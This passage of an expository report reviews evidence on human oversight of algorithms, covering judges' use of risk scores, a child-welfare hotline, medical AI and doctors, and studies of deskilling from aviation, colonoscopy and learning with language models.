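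Judges in Utah departed from the same score in the opposite direction. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a second randomised trial, with 9,855 first arrests in four counties where judges decide from the papers without a hearing. Without the score, judges demanded cash bail against its recommendation in 53% of all cases. Seeing the score reduced that to 46% and raised release without cash bail from 18% to 24% of cases. Whether this was an improvement depends on how one weighs the harm of bail against the harm of crime. Together, the two trials do not support the idea that human reviewers generally soften harsh machine recommendations.

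### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's courts introduced a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s. Defendants who scored below a cutoff were recommended for an alternative to jail or prison, but judges could ignore the recommendation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it, who posed nearly the same risk. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

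That gap was widest in the first two years and then shrank. In most later periods, the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk defendants who avoided jail or prison fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Automation complacency would have produced the opposite pattern, with judges following the score more as they got used to it. One Virginia judge said he relied on experience and likened using the score to consulting a psychic.

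Ignoring the score does not prove that the judges predicted crime better than it did. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the score reduced reoffending, which they attribute partly to judges' leniency towards the young. Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to avoid jail or prison than older ones with the same score, although youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending. Many judges consider young people less culpable, and the score does not account for culpability, so leniency that counts as a prediction error may not be a sentencing mistake. In the researchers' simulation, following every recommendation would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 points relative to older ones, compared with the 4-point rise after the score was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude in the published version of the study that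 strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail decisions, comes closer to measuring the quality of overrides. About 90% of the judges in the study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, the successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose case files mentioned aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult, while the others were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts misconduct poorly. The successful judges seem to have acted on what Meehl called "broken legs", facts outside a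 formula that justify overriding it, while the others acted on facts that didn't justify an override.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on risk-assessment tools, which have had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing. They acknowledge that they did not search the literature systematically, that the good studies cover a few tools in mostly American courts, and that hardly any follow judges over years. The tools are also simple and only moderately accurate. If one defendant will offend or miss court and another will not, existing pretrial scores rank the first as riskier between 64% and 73% of the time. Judges who distrust such a score may still defer to a chatbot that drafts a persuasive ruling.

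### Wrong scores on a child welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect decide whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, software has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. For the most serious cases, a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that a technical fault had given the software wrong information, often zeros in place of a family's history, so some workers had seen the wrong score.

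In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to test whether workers would catch errors that researchers could not ethically have introduced on purpose. Among calls showing a score of 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Calls that should have triggered the supervisor rule led to investigations about equally often whatever score the screen showed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The extra investigations also seem to have been justified. Of the families investigated in the same score range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others.

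Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high, so their review did more to protect children from missed warnings than to protect parents from false ones. When the software wrongly required a supervisor's approval, workers still sent 57% of calls for investigation, compared with 66% of all calls with that requirement. They barely corrected inflated scores lower on the scale.

"Wrong" here means different from the score the software would have given without the fault. The study shows that people can notice a malfunction, but it doesn't show that they judge risk better than software that is working properly. These workers also had unusual advantages. They had heard the call, could open the records that the software had misread, and had learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers trained after the score was introduced would do as well.

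### Compared with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (effect size −0.23).

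These effects are values of Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. If scores on a test typically fall within about ten points of the average, −0.23 means that the combination scored about 2.3 points lower than the better party alone. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen result from the combination would beat a randomly chosen result from the better party alone about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if they were equally good. The difference is small, but oversight laws are based on the assumption that the combination does better.

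The average hides two opposite patterns. Where people were better than the AI, combining them produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. Where the AI was better, adding a person produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One of the experiments in the analysis used the same design for three different tasks, and two of them show the contrast:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Gain from adding AI to the person | Gain from adding the person to AI |
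|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | 9 points | 17 points |

A hotel website that tested its staff only with and without the AI would see a gain of 14 points but miss that the AI alone scored four points higher than the staff using it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This fits the earlier point that a person who can override a more accurate machine improves on it only if she can tell when she is likely to be right and the machine wrong. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average, although much research has gone into both.

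The comparison is demanding. An employer often doesn't know in advance whether its staff or its software is better, and until the employer finds out, a combination that beats one and nearly matches the other may be a sensible choice. Many of the experiments also tested online volunteers on unfamiliar tasks, who lacked the hotline workers' training and access to records.

Newer results are mostly similar. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automatically updated successor to the 2024 analysis, puts the advantage of people working with AI over people alone at 0.53, and their shortfall against the better of the two working alone at −0.35. The first figure is based on 1,955 measurements and the second on only 171, because few of the experiments also tested the AI alone, which is necessary to tell whether adding a human helped. Results also varied widely between experiments.

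*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports an exception. On its own, GPT-4o answered 71% of the test problems correctly, more than the average person did, and people working with it did better still. The gains seem to have come from people who questioned the model and checked its answers rather than just adopting them. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the 2024 analysis suggests that such gains will get harder to achieve as AI gets further ahead of the people checking it.

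### Doctors and simulated patients

Medical AI may already be that far ahead on some tasks. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

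Suppose a physician from this study had the final say over the AI on 100 of the hard cases. If their errors were independent, the AI would be right and the physician wrong in about 53 cases, and the reverse would be true in about six. By overriding the AI, she could correct at most six wrong diagnoses, but she could also replace as many as 53 correct ones with wrong ones. If she could not tell in which six cases she was right and the AI was wrong, patients would be better off if she never overrode it.

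Simulated cases are good for this comparison because both sides can get the same information and the researchers know the correct diagnosis. But journals publish cases because the diagnosis is interesting, so these cases are poor evidence of how often the AI would mistake a cold for a rare disease. Another doctor has also already examined the patient and decided what to write down. In a real clinic, a physician might notice that a patient is hiding how much he drinks, or send a puzzling case to a specialist. The results on emergency cases make it less likely that the AI's lead is limited to rare diseases, but they don't remove these differences from real practice.

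A diagnosis also does not determine which treatment a patient should choose. Two patients with the same cancer may choose differently between surgery that could leave them incontinent and a treatment less likely to cure them. The study supports giving the AI's diagnosis great weight, and perhaps requiring a physician to have a specific reason before departing from it. It does not address who should weigh the treatment options with the patient.

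Comparing doctors with AI does not show how well doctors use it, and *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a model's accuracy does not establish that clinicians reason more accurately with its help. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians worked on diagnostic problems. They scored 75% with their usual resources, 82% when they gave their own opinion before seeing the AI's, and 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first. The AI alone scored 90%. The difference between the AI and the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant, so the trial does not prove that the clinicians made the AI's answers worse, but it gives no evidence that they improved them.

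The case for a human check is stronger where a machine's own record is uneven. *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?* (Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of AI that interprets medical images together with text. Physicians were more accurate with the AI's help than without it, but the evidence on how well the AI diagnoses alone was conflicting.

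### Do reviewers correct discrimination?

Legislators often expect human reviewers to catch unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested this with 1,400 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI that discriminated or one programmed to be fair.

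In one experiment, participants were equally likely to follow a discriminatory AI's recommendations as a fair one's, so their oversight did not prevent the first AI's discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, but participants' own prejudices still affected them. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, and many wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation. The experiment suggests that employers would do better to spend money on fixing the software than on hiring more people to oversee it.

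The result agrees with the earlier experiment, in which 528 people chose between job applicants and their choices shifted towards an AI's racial preference. In both cases, the unfairness was visible only across many decisions, which a single reviewer rarely sees together.

Evidence from courts is less uniform. In Wisconsin, judges avoided much of the unnecessary bail that the PSA would have imposed on non-white arrestees. In Virginia, judges were about three percentage points less likely to spare Black defendants from jail or prison than white defendants in the same high-risk category. Stevenson and Doleac found that racial disparities did not change across the state after it introduced the score, but grew among the judges who responded to it most. Among those judges, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants', partly because Black defendants had higher scores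 and partly because judges made more exceptions for white defendants. Hotline workers in Allegheny County did not significantly widen or narrow racial gaps. A reviewer's discretion can evidently correct a machine's unfairness or add to it, and a law that merely requires discretion does not determine which will happen.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, draws a more radical conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because the promise of oversight gives governments a reason to adopt flawed or controversial systems and lets agencies and suppliers blame the person overseeing the system. He proposes requiring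 agencies to justify a system before they use it.

The first criticism is too sweeping, given later evidence and even some earlier evidence. Hotline workers caught many of the errors caused by the fault, Wisconsin's judges avoided unnecessary bail, and about a tenth of the judges in the override study beat the algorithm. But these successes depended on information that the machine lacked or had misread, and on people who knew how to use it. Legislators seldom check for such information and such people before they require a human reviewer. Green is right that they assume human review works in general, when it works only in some workplaces.

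His second criticism concerns what governments do once they can promise a human check, which experiments on accuracy cannot test. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score at sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. The score's maker kept the method secret, so the judge's final say helped justify the use of a tool that the defendant could not examine. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) adds that debates about oversight focus on whether the professional judges well, but the person subject to the decision also needs room to understand and question it.

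Defenders of oversight rules can reply that governments would adopt many of these systems anyway, and that an imperfect reviewer is then better than none. If Allegheny County had let its software decide, the fault would have left some children at risk without anyone looking at their files. This is a good reply where reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. In the hotel-review experiment they did not, and an agency that has never tested its software alone cannot know whether its own reviewers do.

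Even the hotline case gives Green some support. Workers corrected individual scores but, as far as De-Arteaga and colleagues report, did not realise that the software had a fault. The better they compensated for the fault, the less reason anyone had to look for it. The fault continued to affect every family whose inflated score the workers did not correct, until the county found it.

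## How dependence on automation weakens human skill

Hotline workers in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores partly because they had learned to judge calls before the county introduced its scoring software. New workers see a score beside every call from their first week. The human dominance principle depends on reviewers who can judge soundly without the machine, and fewer people may be able to do that after years of working with one.

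### Four effects on skill

Deskilling, in the strict sense, is the loss of an ability because a machine now does the task. Suppose a radiologist learned to find small tumours unaided and has since worked with detection software for ten years. If she now overlooks tumours she would once have found, she has lost a skill through disuse.

Her younger colleague has used the software since his first day of training, so he may never acquire the skill. This is harder to notice than a decline in skill, because the hospital has no earlier record of him doing the task well.

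People can also hand over a task and keep the skill. A radiologist might let software measure every tumour even though she could do it herself with an on-screen ruler. This saves her time and does no harm as long as she can still measure accurately when she has to.

Finally, someone may keep a skill but lose confidence in it. A radiologist may still be able to recognise a tumour but no longer trust her judgement when the software has marked nothing. Some loss of confidence is justified, because a person who disagrees with a more accurate machine is usually wrong. The loss becomes harmful when the radiologist also doubts her judgement about things the machine cannot detect, or doubts it even when the machine is switched off.

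To detect skill lost through disuse, researchers have to test the same people unaided before and after a period of using the machine. To detect a failure to learn the skill in the first place, they have to compare beginners who trained with the machine to beginners who trained without it. One bad performance when the software breaks down proves neither, because the person may only be out of the habit and may recover within an hour.

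### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known account of why automation erodes skill is by a psychologist at University College London, Lisanne Bainbridge, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about people who run industrial plants from a control room. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate. The operator keeps the leftover tasks, watches the machine and takes over when it fails.
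2. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and knowledge to find the fault. Both fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for years may have become a beginner again.
3. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running does. They also lack a feel for what the plant has been doing. People who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get it.
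4. Watching is no substitute for practice. Even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Engineers therefore add an alarm, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.
5. The company installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator, yet it asks the operator to check that the machine is doing the job well.
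6. The better the machine works, the less practice the operator gets, so the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

If an autopilot hands over control once in 100 flights, a pilot who makes 200 flights a year gets about two real takeovers a year. If engineers improve it to once in 10,000 flights, she can expect one in 50 years, which is longer than her career. Flying is safer overall, but each takeover is more dangerous because the pilot has had less practice.

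Bainbridge called the operator's job of checking the computer "an impossible task". This is true when a computer weighs hundreds of readings every second, because nobody can follow its reasoning in time to object. It is less true for a radiologist, who can study one scan for as long as she likes and may later see a biopsy result. Bainbridge also accepted that a person can judge whether a decision is acceptable overall without retracing how the computer reached it.

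She noticed two further problems that apply well beyond industrial plants. Former manual operators supervised the automated systems of her day, and those systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. A company that tests human oversight in the first years after automating may therefore get results that its next generation of staff cannot repeat. Skill also gives people the confidence to take over. Without skill, she wrote, the job is "very boring but very responsible". At one plant, managers had to be present during the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

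### What airline pilots forget

Bainbridge reasoned from a handful of studies and expected both manual and mental skills to fade, but pilots keep manual skills much better than mental ones. In a 1971 experiment, pilots who had not flown for four months could still handle the controls but had become much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of their position.

Computers now do much of the work of flying an airliner. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, in a Boeing 747 simulator. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic aids off, yet most could still fly that way. Without the autopilot or the display that guides manual flying, they strayed from one of 48 assigned courses while descending towards the airport, and missed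 five of 48 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet.

They had more trouble when they had to navigate by radio beacon, without the computer that normally tracks the route:

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Reach the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Find the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum height | 3 of 16 |
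| Fly the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

The exercise tested a kind of navigation that all 16 pilots had practised thoroughly in training and none had kept up. Only one pilot finished without an error. The pilots could still work the equipment, but many lost track of where they were and what came next.

The researchers also secretly turned off the system that warns of false instrument readings, then gave the pilots such readings. When every airspeed reading was wrong, all 16 pilots remarked that something was odd, but 15 followed the false readings until they got a warning that the aircraft was close to stalling. Half of the pilots set off at most two of these warnings before they solved the problem, and the rest set off between four and 13.

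Nobody had tested these pilots before they began flying automated aircraft, so the experiment cannot measure how much their skills had declined. Some may never have been good navigators. They also had less help than on a real flight, where a copilot would probably have pointed out some of the errors. The copilot in the experiment, a working 747 pilot helping the researchers, carried out orders but offered no advice. The better evidence for disuse is that the same pilots did well at one kind of skill and badly at the other, as expected from the results of the 1971 experiment.

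Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can preserve their mental skills by following the flight closely while the computer navigates. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), though distraction at the time could have caused these errors without any loss of skill. Pilots who said they sometimes refreshed their skills by practising with puzzling instrument readings handled instrument failures no better than the others, possibly because they had rehearsed only a few familiar faults.

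To override a machine well, a pilot has to recognize that it is wrong and work out what is true instead. These abilities seem to fade first, while the pilot can still fly by hand.

### Air France 447

An Air France Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on the way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. It had been in a stall for more than three minutes. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the crew has to lower the nose to recover. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators, sets out the sequence in universal time:

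- 02:02: The captain leaves the cockpit to rest, and two copilots take over.
- 02:10:05: The autopilot disconnects, probably because ice crystals have blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The copilot who is flying pulls the nose up. The aircraft climbs at up to 7,000 feet a minute and slows down.
- Within the next minute: The aircraft approaches a stall and then enters it. A stall warning sounds continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentions it.
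- About 02:11:35: The captain returns. The copilots tell him that they have lost control.
- About 02:12: The aircraft falls through 31,500 feet with its nose up and its wings meeting the air at about 40 degrees.
- 02:14:28: The aircraft hits the sea.

The investigators attributed the accident to many factors besides any flying skill the pilots had lost through years of automation. Airlines and manufacturers already knew that ice could block the pitot tubes, and Air France had fitted newer tubes to the first of its aircraft two days before the accident. EASA had studied the problem and decided not to require the change.

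The cockpit instruments and warnings also misled the crew. No message clearly showed that the airspeed readings disagreed. The bars that guide a pilot's steering disappeared and reappeared several times, and they sometimes indicated that he should raise the nose. The stall warning depended on measurements that the computers rejected at very low speeds. It could therefore stop as the stall got worse and start again when a pilot's correct response began to bring the aircraft out of it.

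Teamwork broke down too. The captain had left without clearly naming a deputy, and the less experienced of the two copilots implicitly took that role. When the autopilot disconnected, both were startled and stopped telling each other what they were trying to do.

Lack of skill was one of these causes, but it seems likelier that the copilots had never acquired the skill they needed than that they had lost it. They had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. They had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude and when they expected the warning. Automation still played a part, because the autopilot normally flies the aircraft at cruising height, so pilots get no routine practice at flying by hand there.

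The simulator experiment supports the same conclusion. Fifteen of its 16 pilots also let false airspeed readings bring them close to a stall, but 14 lowered the nose at the first warning. They were in a simulator and presumably expected trouble, whereas the Air France crew was flying through cloud and turbulence at night. Better training might have saved flight 447, but so might better pitot tubes, a clearer display or having the captain in his seat.

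### Colonoscopies in Poland

Medicine offers a closer test of whether experts get worse. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI tools draw a box around possible growths on the screen.

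*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

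The doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). If the rate had stayed the same, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

There are several reasons to doubt that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards (with and without AI). Those extra patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have shown whether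 they were hurrying. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the season may have mattered, since the study compared mostly autumn with mostly winter.

Another result points to a change in the patients. On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. This was also lower than before the centres had AI, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Perhaps the tool only partly made up for the doctors' lost attention. But if the new patients had fewer adenomas, the detection rates with and without AI would both have fallen too.

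The fall may also have mattered less to patients than it seems. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, after the change as before it. But these are rare, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Even if AI did cause the fall, disuse would be an odd explanation, because the doctors had decades of experience and still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's box to appear on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors become less motivated and less focused, and an earlier eye-tracking experiment found that doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when they used AI. If so, the doctors kept their skill but stopped applying it fully, and they could presumably start again.

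### What happened after doctors gave up the tool

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested whether any harm lasts in a Norwegian trial. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more, so the Norwegian percentages below are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

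| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, while still using AI on other days |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after giving up AI |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after giving up AI |

Neither Norwegian group's performance without AI was significantly different at the end than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 7% lower, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. That range excludes a loss as large as the main Polish estimate (31% lower odds) but allows a smaller one. The evidence about the less experienced doctors is weaker because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. They also gained many months of ordinary experience between the first and last phases, which could have hidden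 some harm from AI.

The two studies are compatible if the effect exists only while doctors are using AI for part of their work, as Pedersen and colleagues themselves suggest. The loss of skill would then be temporary, but it would still be a problem for any hospital where the tool is available only on some days.

In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and found no decline in their performance in examinations without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on that study, reports that doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients improved even without the tool, while those below that rate stayed about the same. It also notes that some of the researchers had helped to develop the AI. The better doctors might have improved with three years of experience anyway.

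Trainees are most at risk of never acquiring the skill, but the little evidence about them is encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies. The study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the result.

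Budzyń and colleagues described their Polish study as hypothesis-generating, so its result should be tested in a proper trial. On the evidence so far, it would be wrong to tell patients that AI has made their doctors permanently worse at finding cancer.

### Learning with language models

Most research on language models examines whether people learn something new with a model's help, so it can show when people fail to learn a skill, but seldom when they lose one they already had.

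Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a field experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish secondary school, published in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. The pupils practised mathematics problems in class, then took an exam on the same material without help. One group practised with a chatbot based on GPT-4 that answered their questions directly. Another used a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, drawing on solutions and common mistakes supplied by teachers. A third group had only books and notes.

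Practice marks were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor than with books and notes. In the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than pupils who had practised without AI, and did not realise that they had learned less. Pupils who had used the tutor scored about the same as those without AI. The exam measured real ability, but only on material that the pupils had practised shortly before. GPT-4 got many of the problems wrong, so a newer model would presumably raise practice marks further, but more accurate answers would not give pupils who copy them any more practice.

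Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar effect among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic. They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete two tasks with a Python library they did not know. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz immediately afterwards, without AI, the programmers who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill programmers need to check what an AI has written. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

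Scores seemed to depend on how programmers used the assistant. Those who handed it the whole task, or kept asking it to fix their errors, mostly scored below 40% on the quiz. Those who asked it to explain concepts, or had it write code and then questioned it until they understood, scored 65% or more. These groups were tiny and chose their own approach, so the higher scores may be due as much to curiosity as to method. The quiz also measured learning from only one session. Programmers who use the library every week may catch up, or they may keep delegating and fall further behind.

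For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, led by Hao-Ping Lee, surveyed 319 experienced workers who used AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of that use. Workers reported less critical thinking on tasks where they had more confidence in the AI, and more where they had confidence in themselves. The researchers asked people to recall their effort on individual tasks and did not test anyone's ability, though newspapers widely reported the results as evidence that AI weakens the mind. A manager who reports thinking less hard about a routine email may have handed over the task sensibly and kept the skill.

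Survey respondents who trusted their own ability seemed to keep checking AI output, but the survey cannot show why. AI may lead people who doubt their ability to stop thinking critically, or people who dislike a task may both doubt their ability and give it little thought.

André Barcaui (2025) had 120 undergraduates study a topic with or without ChatGPT and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had used ChatGPT answered 57.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 68.5% for the others. The test measured lasting knowledge, but only of one topic after one period of study.

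In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 people over three sessions as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. Eighteen returned for a fourth session, up to four months after the first, in which ChatGPT users wrote unaided and unaided writers used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker connections between brain regions than people who had written unaided. But only nine people switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided, and they had less practice at writing these essays alone than the comparison group. Weaker connections also do not necessarily mean worse writing.

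Together these experiments give fairly good evidence that people learn less when a language model does the work for them, at least in the short run. None tested whether skilled professionals become less able after years of using one. A law firm should therefore worry more about trainees who have never drafted a contract alone than about partners who drafted hundreds before chatbots existed.

### When a lost skill matters

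Some skills are not worth keeping. Few people can still navigate by the stars or work out a square root by hand, and most are no worse off. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) take this view of the Polish study in a letter to the journal. They describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise one part of a job less because a tool does it reliably, and give more attention to other parts. A doctor who no longer scans every frame for growths might look more carefully in the folds where growths can be hidden.

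Simple arithmetic supports this view when the machine is good and nearly always available. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 points. Suppose it also lowers the rate by 6.0 points whenever it is off. If doctors use AI in a share *s* of examinations, they find adenomas in more patients overall when

8.1 × *s* > 6.0 × (1 − *s*)

which is true if *s* is above about 43%. A hospital that used AI for nine examinations in ten would come out well ahead, even if its doctors had become worse without it.

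The calculation assumes that the trials compared AI with doctors performing at their normal level. Budzyń and colleagues point out that doctors in such trials also switched between working with and without AI, so their results without AI may have been artificially low, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI. In Budzyń and colleagues' own data, the detection rate with AI was lower than the rate before AI was introduced, so no value of *s* would give a gain.

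Van de Sande's team accept that reallocation becomes unsafe when an institution fails to preserve the skills it needs for times when the machine is absent, degraded or misleading. An absence matters more when the work cannot wait. If a hiring tool breaks down, the manager can postpone interviews for a week, but an airliner's crew must be able to navigate as soon as their automated system fails. Bainbridge similarly distinguished plants that can shut down cheaply from processes that somebody has to keep stable. She argued that even a skilled operator is too slow when a failure develops within seconds, so designers need a reliable automatic response. If they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system.

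Unusual cases are a different problem, because the machine is still running and may appear to work normally. In the same set of letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov, two gastroenterologists, warn that AI helps less in detecting serrated polyps, another type of growth that can become cancer. Current tools also do not alert a doctor who withdraws the camera too fast or leaves part of the bowel wall out of view. A doctor who has learned to look for the tool's boxes instead of growths would miss what the tool misses. Reviewers also have the most to add in rare cases, since Meehl's "broken legs" are facts too uncommon to be included in a formula.

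Lost skills matter most when people have to judge whether the machine is right. A calculator is easy to trust because mathematicians can prove the right answer without one. Biopsies can show whether a tumour-detection tool was right in many cases, but radiologists still have to decide which patients need one. If they learned from the tool what a suspicious shadow looks like, they may never order the biopsies that would reveal its mistakes. In sentencing or hiring, where no such test exists, the main standard is what experienced people would decide. If a generation of judges or managers had learned that standard from the software, they would tend to agree with it even where it was wrong, and rising agreement could be mistaken for proof that the software had improved.

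## Who is responsible when the human defers or overrides

A radiologist who learned from her software what a tumour looks like still signs the report and is answerable for it. That responsibility is one of the main reasons for giving humans the final say. If she misses a tumour, the patient knows who has to explain it, and she has a reason to look carefully. But she can also be held answerable for something she could not have prevented.

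Philosophers usually hold that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. People who supervise machines also need a real chance to act, because a driver who learns of the danger a fifth of a second before the crash cannot brake in time. Crootof and colleagues propose a similar test, under which a person may fairly bear responsibility if she has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision.

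People are sometimes to blame for not meeting these conditions. A radiologist who skipped the training on her software cannot excuse a mistake by saying she did not know the software's limits. If the hospital never offered the training, she has a good excuse and the hospital bears more of the responsibility.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can take the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

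Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. It started when a pipe became blocked, and managers had known about problems with that pipe for weeks. A valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. No instrument showed whether water still covered the reactor core, and misleading readings convinced the operators that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

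American news reports on Air France 447 also concentrated on the pilots. Elish traces part of the problem to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the required time to take over. By that definition, only the pilot can have failed when a handover goes wrong, even if it demanded more than most pilots could manage.

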